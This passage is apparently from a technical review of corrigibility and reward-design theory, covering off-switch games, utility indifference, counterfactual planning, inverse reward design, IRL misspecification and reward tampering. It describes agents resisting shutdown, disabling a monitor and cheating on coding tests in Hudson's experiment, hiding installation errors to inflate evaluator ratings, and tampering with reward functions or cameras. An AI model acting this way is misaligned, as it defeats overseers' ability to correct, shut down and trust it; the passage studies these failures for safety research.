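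Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is large, working robots also shut down and are no use to anyone. If it equals what the robot would have expected to get by continuing from the button state, the robot has no reason to give up any reward to avoid that state, but it will still avoid it for a tiny gain, such as the chance to reuse the button's parts.

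### Missing features and a test for them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied less drastic errors. In its model, a person gives an order each round, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot infers the weights from past orders. People sometimes give bad orders, so a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of the weights as by always obeying.

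In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but it eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. The drawback, which Dietterich describes, is that a more complex model needs more data.

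Misjudging the person's reliability had no effect on a robot that used the weights under which the orders were most likely, because the error only multiplies all these weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The error does affect a robot that averages over all plausible weights. Averaging is optimal when the model is correct, so the optimal design is the more fragile one here, as it was with Doyle's regulator.

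Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The maximum-likelihood robot follows its first order if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so an order to take it suggests that the person cares about something missing from the robot's model. To run the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders and calculates what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is clearly below 1, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the robot without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

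Carey found a case where a robot with a wrong model passes the test. The person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as one action, which the robot always carries out in the worse way. Every order matches the robot's prediction. The test compares predictions with orders, so it can't detect a difference that the model doesn't represent. After the trial period, the robot takes the worse action forever, and if the better action was to shut down, it never shuts down.

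Carey considers a shutdown button a last resort, and so thinks it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being correct. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an agent with some incentive to keep the module intact. The off-switch theorem would then matter less, because the module would work even if the agent had no uncertainty.

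### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI then has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, and Armstrong's idea was to remove that reason by making the AI indifferent. Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent takes an action a, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. Its utility is

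- U_N, the normal utility, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a), a utility for shutting down plus a correction, if someone does.

The correction is the difference between what the agent expects in the two cases:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

If the agent expects a utility of 10 from continuing and 2 from shutting down, the correction adds 8 to the value of shutting down, so both are worth 10. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction will shut down when someone presses the button and will not give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

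The proof works for any transition probabilities, because the expectations in f(a) are the agent's own. Suppose the agent expects continuing to yield 10, but it would really yield only 3. The agent still compares 10 with 10, so it is still indifferent. Utility indifference therefore tolerates much larger errors in the transition probabilities than a cost limit does.

But the planner and the correction must use the same expectations. If the designers calculate f(a) in advance from another model, which predicts 9 for continuing, the agent values a press at 9 and no press at 10. It would then give up as much as 0.4 in expected utility to reduce the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Soares and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. The agent now expects more from continuing, so it has a reason to resist shutdown unless the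 correction changes too. The agent also has to recognise a press correctly, and the designers have to define a safe shutdown, which is difficult for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

An indifferent agent also makes no effort to protect its button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would give up any amount of its ability to shut down for any gain in normal utility, however small. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy construction machines and won't spend a minute making the software obey shutdown commands. So if a robot's map omits the button's cable, the robot has no incentive to check for a cable before driving across the floor.

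Another problem arises even with a perfect model. Before the agent observes whether the button has been pressed, it acts as if it were certain that nobody will press it. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, its expected utility given no press is 10, because heads is then the only outcome without a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

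### Planning in a deliberately false model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, deliberately uses a false belief of this kind. The agent learns a model of its environment, and its designers build in a change to that model. The agent finds the best action in the changed model and takes it in reality. For an agent with a stop button, the button has no effect in the changed model, so there the agent carries on after a press. In reality, a separate rule makes it do nothing once someone has pressed the button. The agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press, because it loses nothing from a press in the model.

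A second design has an input terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. An agent that plans with an accurate model has a strong incentive to misuse the terminal, because it can either make 10 paperclips for a reward of 10 or enter a new reward function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step. In Holtman's changed model, the current reward function scores all future steps regardless of what anyone enters, so entering a new one adds no reward and takes time that the agent could use to make paperclips.

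After the stop button is pressed, the real agent stops but the modelled agent continues. Total variation distance, the usual measure of model error, can therefore reach its maximum of 1, in which case the simulation lemma gives a vacuous bound. The safety argument still works, and it depends on the model being wrong in this way.

The safety guarantee also depends on the rest of the model being accurate enough. Holtman lists several ways the stop-button agent could still fail. The model includes people, and the agent might find that threatening them increases paperclip production, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. An error in the learned model might lead the agent to choose an action that damages the real stop mechanism as a side effect. A random action the agent takes to learn could do the same.

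The input terminal has a similar weakness. An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal may still dismantle it to make paperclips from the metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and providing scrap metal that is easier to get nearby, which works only if the learned model contains both facts. Holtman also proposes a safeguard that stops the agent when its expected utility exceeds a threshold, since this suggests it has become too powerful. But the agent calculates its expected utility with the learned model, so if it underestimates its own power, it could stay below the threshold even after becoming too powerful.

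Holtman concludes that no method can provably reduce these risks to zero and recommends several redundant safety mechanisms. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), includes the dependence on the environment in its theorem. Holtman proves there that a corrigibility layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes" and warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

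### Five weighted utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves theorems that explicitly allow for error. They concern an off-switch game in which the agent and the person may each observe only part of the situation, and the agent can also send a message. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅.

| Utility | What it rewards | Range |
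|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for approval, as opposed to acting without it or switching itself off | −1 or 1 |
| U₂, switch access | Leaving the predicted probability that the switch works unchanged | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | Sending only true statements | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, reversibility | Leaving the expected values of a set of auxiliary goals unchanged | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, task | Doing the job | −B to B |

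The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with large enough gaps that the safety utilities take priority over the task. Suppose the agent acts without approval. If it waited instead, it would gain 2α₁ from U₁ and could lose at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ from the other utilities. The difference is a safety margin, and lies and irreversible steps have margins of their own:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for acting without approval;
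- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for lying;
- Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅ for irreversible steps, where |c_min| is the size of the smallest penalty that U₄ can impose.

If all three are positive, an agent that maximises the sum exactly never fails in any of these ways. For an imperfect agent, Nayebi proves that

probability of failure ≤ C × (control error + 4 × model error), with C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

With weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, B = 1 and c_min = −1 (the most favourable value), the margins are 28, 28 and 8, so C is about 0.196. With no control error, the bound is vacuous once the model error exceeds about 1.3. Total utility ranges from −101 to 61, so this threshold is less than 1% of the span of 162. Other weights could raise it to at most about 1.1% of the span. To guarantee a failure probability below 1%, the model error would have to be below 0.013.

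In this theorem, "model error" means the largest difference between the learned utility and the true utility over all possible histories, so it measures errors in the objective, not in the transition probabilities. It is much stricter than the mean-squared error that the paper's abstract mentions. Suppose a learned utility is exact on 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely histories and wrong by 40 on the last. Its mean-squared error is only 0.16, but its model error is 40, about thirty times the level at which the bound becomes vacuous. Model exploitation could also lead a planner to that one history.

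The bound is looser than it needs to be. Control error is the true utility that the agent loses compared with the best policy. Every failure reduces true utility by at least one of the margins, so C times the control error is a valid bound without the other term. But nobody can measure control error without knowing the true utility. If an agent perfectly maximises the learned utility and has correct beliefs about the world, its control error is at most twice the model error. Its probability of failure is then at most 2C times the model error, a bound that becomes vacuous once the model error reaches about 2.5.

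A wrong world model affects the five utilities differently. U₁ depends only on whether the agent waits, so in the single-step game an agent that maximises the sum will wait no matter how wrong its beliefs about the environment are. Nayebi points out that it will also wait for a person who makes mistakes, unlike the robot in the original off-switch game. This is an advance, and it comes from rewarding the agent for waiting instead of relying on it to value the person's opinion.

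U₂ and U₄, however, depend on the agent's predictions. Suppose the delivery robot asks permission to park in a storage room whose walls block the radio signal from its off switch, and its model doesn't include this effect. The person agrees, the robot parks, and the switch no longer works. U₂ is still zero because the predicted probability that the switch works hasn't changed, so this is not a failure under the theorem's definitions. This kind of error in U₂ and U₄ doesn't count as model error either, because the true utility is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs.

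Waiting for approval also helps only if the person gives sensible answers. In Nayebi's example, a corrigible agent's action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. If the person always says yes, the result is −2 every time. To guarantee a benefit, the theorem therefore assumes that the person is vigilant, meaning that they switch the agent off whenever acting has a lower expected value than shutting down.

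### More than one round

The multi-round version is much weaker. Correcting a mistake in one round may change all later rounds, and the proof allows for the worst case. The largest possible size of the reward in one round is B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Each margin must exceed 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

This condition rules out almost every agent that plans ahead. The third margin is at most α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So α₄ must exceed 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), which means γ must be below 1/9. Taking the first margin into account lowers this limit to 1/11, and for the weights in the example it is about 0.038. An agent that meets the condition weights a reward in the next round less than a tenth as much as a reward now, while planning agents often use discount factors of 0.99.

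Nayebi states in the appendix that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 if c_min is −1, because the designers can increase α₄ while keeping it smaller than the first three weights. But they can't increase α₄ far without increasing those weights too, which raises B_max. For γ of 1/2 and above, Nayebi acknowledges that a larger α₁ is not enough and proposes reward clipping, which caps per-round rewards. This doesn't work if the cap applies to every round. With rewards between −k and k, correcting a mistake gains at most 2k, and the allowance for later rounds is 2kγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2k when γ is 1/2 or more. Nayebi also suggests larger gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but these would raise B_max as well.

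The failure bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because it contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … with one term per round. A failure in a late round reduces the agent's discounted utility very little, so even a nearly optimal agent may often fail in late rounds. A small γ, which the first condition requires, makes the sum grow faster. With the example weights, γ = 0.03 and no control error, the bound for two rounds is vacuous once the model error exceeds about 0.011. For five rounds, the threshold is about 0.0000003.

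Two further parts of the theorem provide little reassurance. The first bounds a "control meter", which measures from 0 to 1 how much oversight people have lost. If the agent commits no failures, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, that bound is 0.996. The second part guarantees a net benefit to people if the lowest expected task utility in any safe round is at least B. Since B is also the highest possible task utility, every safe round would have to reach that maximum, and the formula for the permitted error then gives exactly zero.

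Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Over a limited number of steps, a verifier can run the agent in simulation many times and estimate how often it violates corrigibility, though the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy. The procedure in the proof accepts any agent whose estimated violation rate is below a quarter, although the theorem defines a safe agent as one with a rate of zero.

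### Rewarding acceptance and ignoring lifespan

An agent with a discount factor below 1/11 is almost myopic. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the agent completely myopic and puts the long-term consequences into the reward instead. The agent can refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. Whether or not it accepts updates, its reward for an action includes the value it predicts for taking that action and refusing them. Accepting adds a small bonus δ, so for every action, accepting is better than refusing by exactly δ.

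This comparison doesn't depend on correct beliefs, because the same prediction appears on both sides and cancels. But the agent's choice of action does depend on them. Suppose reaching a target is worth 10, a shutdown signal arrives on the way with probability 0.5, and the agent could first press a button that disables the signal but reduces the total value by 1. If the agent knows that it can always refuse shutdown, going straight to the target has a predicted value of 10 and pressing the button has a value of 9, so it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the signal comes. If it wrongly believes that refusals work only 70% of the time, the predicted value of going straight to the target falls to 8.5. It then presses the button, which blocks the signal it would have accepted.

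Hudson acknowledges that the design doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, and that an agent may block them as an unintended side effect. The theorem that corrigibility doesn't reduce performance also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. People may well treat a corrigible agent differently, although Hudson expects they would cooperate with it more. An extension to agents that create other agents assumes a known list of actions that would create incorrigible agents, so the guarantee wouldn't cover any such action missing from the list.

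In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models took coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt also described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, although the models still cheated about as often. The prompt explained the monitor, so the experiment tested the models' incentives and not what happens if they are mistaken about how shutdown works.

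*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about which preferences lead an agent to resist shutdown. The theorem considers agents that care only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under several further assumptions about rational choice, such an agent prevents shutdown whenever it prefers the prospects that follow from doing so. These prospects are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that overestimates how much good it would do by staying on has a reason to resist that it would not have with an accurate model.

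Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that compares only histories of the same length. Because it never weighs a shorter history against a longer one, it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one, and a wrong estimate of when someone will shut it down should matter little. Hudson objects that this agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The agent ignores longer histories if its model gives survival a probability of zero, but plans fully for them if the probability is one in a million, so a tiny error in the model can completely change what the agent does after the command.

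## Reward design guarantees when the model is wrong

A robot rewarded only for reaching the mail room learns almost nothing from the many early trips that fail. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, but these can change what the agent ends up doing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a learning agent controlled a bicycle. The experimenters rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

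### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), each step costs 1, the goal is worth 100, and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing. Without the penalty for stepping back, each step forward and back would earn a net 1, and an agent that repeated this forever would collect more than 100. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the potential to potentials in physics. Height is a familiar example, since a walk that ends where it began gains no height.

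The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. By definition, Q(s, a) is the expected value of R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where R is the original reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)].

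The first bracket is the shaped reward, so this is the equation that defines optimal values in the shaped problem. Its solution is Q − Φ. Subtracting Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

This argument works for any transition probabilities. It also works for the value of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward is safe for designers who know nothing more about the MDP, because it may change the best policy.

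The shaping theorem compares two rewards in the same environment, so it doesn't cover differences between the model and the real environment. If the delivery robot's model underestimates the risk of falling near the stairwell, the robot picks the same dangerous route with or without shaping. The theorem also doesn't show that the original reward was correct.

The shaping guarantee also assumes that the agent plans to the end of the task. Over n steps, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead therefore favors states with a high potential, and a badly chosen potential can mislead it. For an agent that learns by trial and error, shaping only changes where learning starts. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an agent makes the same updates as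 one that gets no shaping rewards but has the potential added to its initial value estimates.

The discount factor in F must also match the agent's. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point first. A designer who assumes γ = 0.99 gives the halfway point a potential of 1,000, which adds 990 to the reward for going there and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving. If the agent's γ is also 0.99, these changes cancel, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. If the agent's γ is 0.98, they add 10 to the value of the detour, since 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10.

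### The written reward as evidence

Shaping leaves a wrong reward as wrong as it was. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, try to correct one by treating the reward that the designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer wanted. They assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, which they call the training environment. The probability of a written reward, given the true one, is proportional to

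exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment),

where β measures how good the designer is at this job. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward. It then draws a sample of possible rewards and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map had dirt and grass, and the designer's reward favoured dirt. The test map also had lava on 5% of its cells, which the designer had never considered. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. The inverse reward design robot had no evidence about lava, because any reward for it would have produced the same behaviour on the training map. It therefore planned for the worst case and went around. This worked even when the robot had no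 lava detector and only 50 raw sensor features per cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The inverse reward design robot faced a harder inference, because the behaviour it reasoned about was planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor features.

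The robot's caution depends on knowing what the training environment contained. Suppose an operator writes a reward with no penalty for passing an open stairwell. The true penalty is either 0 or 10, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The operator could have written either value. Passing the stairwell saves time worth 1 in reward, and β is 1.

- If the training building had no stairwell, both versions of the reward produce the same behaviour there. The robot still gives the penalty of 10 a probability of 0.5, and stays away from stairwells.
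- If the robot's record of the training building wrongly shows a stairwell on the short route, the missing penalty looks deliberate. An operator who minded stairwells would have left it out with a probability of about 0.0001, and one who didn't mind with a probability of 0.73. The probability of a penalty falls to 0.00017, and a sample of 1,000 possible rewards would contain no penalty 84% of the time.

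A wrong model of the designer can have the same effect. Suppose the training building did have a stairwell, but operators overlook such features 10% of the time. The correct probability of a penalty is then about 12%, roughly 700 times the robot's estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leave systematic mistakes to future work.

The robot's list of possible rewards also matters. If the robot describes terrain by its colour values and considers only weighted sums of them, probably none of the rewards on its list comes close to the true one. Carey's faulty robot had the same problem, because it had no hypothesis in which the risky action was harmful. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the remaining assumptions. The robot has to know the written reward, the set of rewards that the designer chose from, and how an agent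 behaves under each of them.

When these assumptions hold, the method protects against one kind of omission, a feature that the designer forgot to include in the reward. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The method does not protect against errors in the predicted results of actions, which a planner can exploit whatever its reward is.

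### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers which reward would explain a person's observed behavior, instead of being given a written reward. The program needs a model of how what people want leads to what they do.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot supply that model. The paper describes a person as a pair, a reward R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. Someone who always walks around the open stairwell may dislike falling and plan well, or may want to fall and plan as badly as possible. Every reward is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the program knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

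Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does the pair with both the planner and the reward reversed, which needs a program only a few symbols longer. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts that way, are about as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any realistic account of a person's biases is much longer than these. An agent that picks one of the compatible rewards and maximises it could incur at least half of the largest possible loss.

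People infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake, and that designers have to build some of these in. The standard assumption is that people are nearly rational. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are more likely but people still make mistakes. This model of people is misspecified, so designers need to know how much damage a small misspecification can do.

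Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong value of β, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses high-reward actions, does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. Milli and colleagues found the same for their obedient robot, where misjudging the person's reliability only rescaled the inferred reward weights.

The guarantees are much weaker for two other parameters, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5, so a random guess would give an error of about 0.5. Skalse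 and Abate prove that if the program's assumed value for either parameter is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 is possible.

These results follow from the invariance that makes shaping safe. A program cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, because they lead to the same behaviour. This is harmless if the discount factor is right, since all the versions rank policies in the same order. If the discount factor is wrong, the versions rank policies differently, as in the detour example, and the program cannot determine which version to use.

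Errors in transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose a person's choices show that the short route is worth exactly 1 to them. They know the risk of a fall is 0.02, and they value a safe arrival at 3 and a fall at −97, which averages to 1. The program's model puts the risk at 0.001. At that risk, the choices fit rewards of 0 for arriving and 1,000 for falling, or 2 for arriving and −998 for falling, because both pairs average to 1. At the real risk of 0.02, the route is worth 20 under the first pair and −18 under the second. If the program used the correct risk, more than one pair would still fit the choices, but the route would be worth 1 under all of them.

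Small errors in the observed behaviour can be equally damaging. A person who hardly cares about an outcome chooses almost at random, so a tiny change in how often they pick each action can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can be large but consist mostly of shaping terms that have no effect on behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any model and any set of observations, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is more than half the maximum possible. But this person must be biased at exactly the actions that the program observed, which is unlikely in practice.

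Their positive result assumes that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person's behaviour and the model,

where c measures how strongly the data favour one set of parameters over others. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. When the person has a wrong idea of the transition probabilities, the divergence is at most

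2 × number of actions × largest reward × Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest sum of absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and Δ = 0.001, this is 0.8 for γ = 0.9 and 80 for γ = 0.99. The effective horizon appears twice, as in the simulation lemma, and for long-range planners the bound again says very little.

In experiments, the error was much smaller than the theory allows. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over a slippery grid world. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the player came closer to the real behaviour. However, the program had to infer only one number each time, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing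 pad.

The two sets of theorems are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters, since a small reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Designers can probably expect small errors if they restrict the reward to a few parameters that the data can determine, and if the true reward is among the remaining candidates. Without such a restriction, a better model of people doesn't guarantee a better reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer theoretical study, expects that nobody will ever fully eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors in the model of people, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

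The kind of error matters here too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared programs that knew a simulated person's bias with programs that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further on, and a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to them.

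*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. For example, a shopper might buy a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot believes they had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward. Some of these errors are much less harmful, and the paper suggests that designers could deliberately err in the safer direction.

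### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The wrong world model may also belong to a human evaluator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts by an AI system, a program infers a reward that fits their preferences, and the system trains on that reward. If the evaluators have full information and are Boltzmann-rational, enough comparisons determine the value of every attempt up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

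*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if evaluators see only part of each attempt. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and prefers the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1 because the user doesn't know what to fix. An evaluator who sees no error message and thinks the installation worked with probability 0.8 expects a value of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6, compared with 0 when an error is visible. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors when an installation fails, although the user would be better off seeing them.

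Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant makes its work look better than it is. They also define a second failure, overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. They prove that if what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened, and training produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, the policy shows at least one of these failures.

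The error comes from the evaluator's model of the assistant. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, including how often it hid errors, would judge its work correctly on average. Real evaluators don't know this, and training keeps changing the assistant's behaviour. Lang and colleagues consider a program that has a correct model of what evaluators see and believe. The program can sometimes recover the true values, but in other cases many different values fit the same feedback, and this ambiguity can allow an arbitrarily large loss.

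### Tampering with the reward function

Even a well-chosen reward function has to be stored somewhere, and a capable agent might find it easier to change the function than to do its job. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse when an agent has a reason to do this. They use causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each decision, reward and other relevant variable, and an arrow wherever one may directly affect another. An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may have no incentive.

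In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent that maximises its future rewards changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

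The proposed solution is current-reward optimization, which works like Holtman's design with the input terminal. The agent scores every plan with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier, shorter treatment, points out that this requires a model-based agent, because the agent has to simulate the future before scoring it.

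There are two versions. One agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, so it tries to preserve the function it has. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason either to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prove that the second agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if two kinds of arrow are missing from the diagram:

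- The stored reward function doesn't affect the rest of the environment, except through the agent's actions.
- The reward for a situation depends on the situation, and not on which reward function is stored at that time.

Because the diagram contains no probabilities, the result holds for any transition probabilities, as the shaping theorem does, but a single extra arrow can invalidate it. Suppose the delivery robot has a screen that shows its current priorities, and people step aside when the screen says that speed comes first. This adds an arrow from the stored reward function to the people in the corridor. The robot now has a reason to change its stored reward function, because people would then move out of its way, and faster deliveries score higher under its present function. It finds no downside to the change because it plans as if it would keep following its present priorities, but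 after the change it follows the new ones.

A third arrow matters for the first kind of agent. If the reward function carries information about how the environment works, the agent may change that function just to see how the user reacts.

The guarantee depends on whether the agent's model includes the arrow. If the designers forget the screen but the agent learns from experience that people react to it, the proof doesn't apply to that agent. If the agent's model also omits the screen, the agent has no incentive to tamper, although it might still change its priorities by accident.

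Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that try to learn the intended reward from what users do and say. Such agents can prepare for several possible rewards, but they depend heavily on assumptions about how users' preferences relate to this data. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to specify it. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. As a safeguard, designers can make the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that users can replace the process if it causes trouble.

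An agent can also leave its reward function unchanged and feed it false input. In another version of the example, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image, since an agent with a good model knows that the pictures aren't diamonds. But the remedy fails if the agent's model can't represent pictures on the lens, because the agent will then believe the diamonds are real.

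Replacing the model with a better one is risky too. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining it stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function takes only these numbers as input, so it now rewards the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the environment has changed. Designers who retrain the world model therefore have to check that the reward function still matches the model's encoding of beliefs.

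## Proofs that hold for a whole set of models

A cost limit proved for one world model may fail if the real environment differs from that model. One remedy is to prove the limit for a whole set of models. Designers choose an uncertainty set, the world models they consider possible, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set. If the real environment is in the set, the policy performs at least as well in reality as in its worst case, so designers don't have to add an allowance for model error.

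A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set in place of fixed transition probabilities. The idea dates from 1973. In 2005, Iyengar worked out how to solve such problems efficiently, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui in a separate paper.

### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary planner computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, using the Bellman equation. The robust version looks for the worst model before it compares actions:

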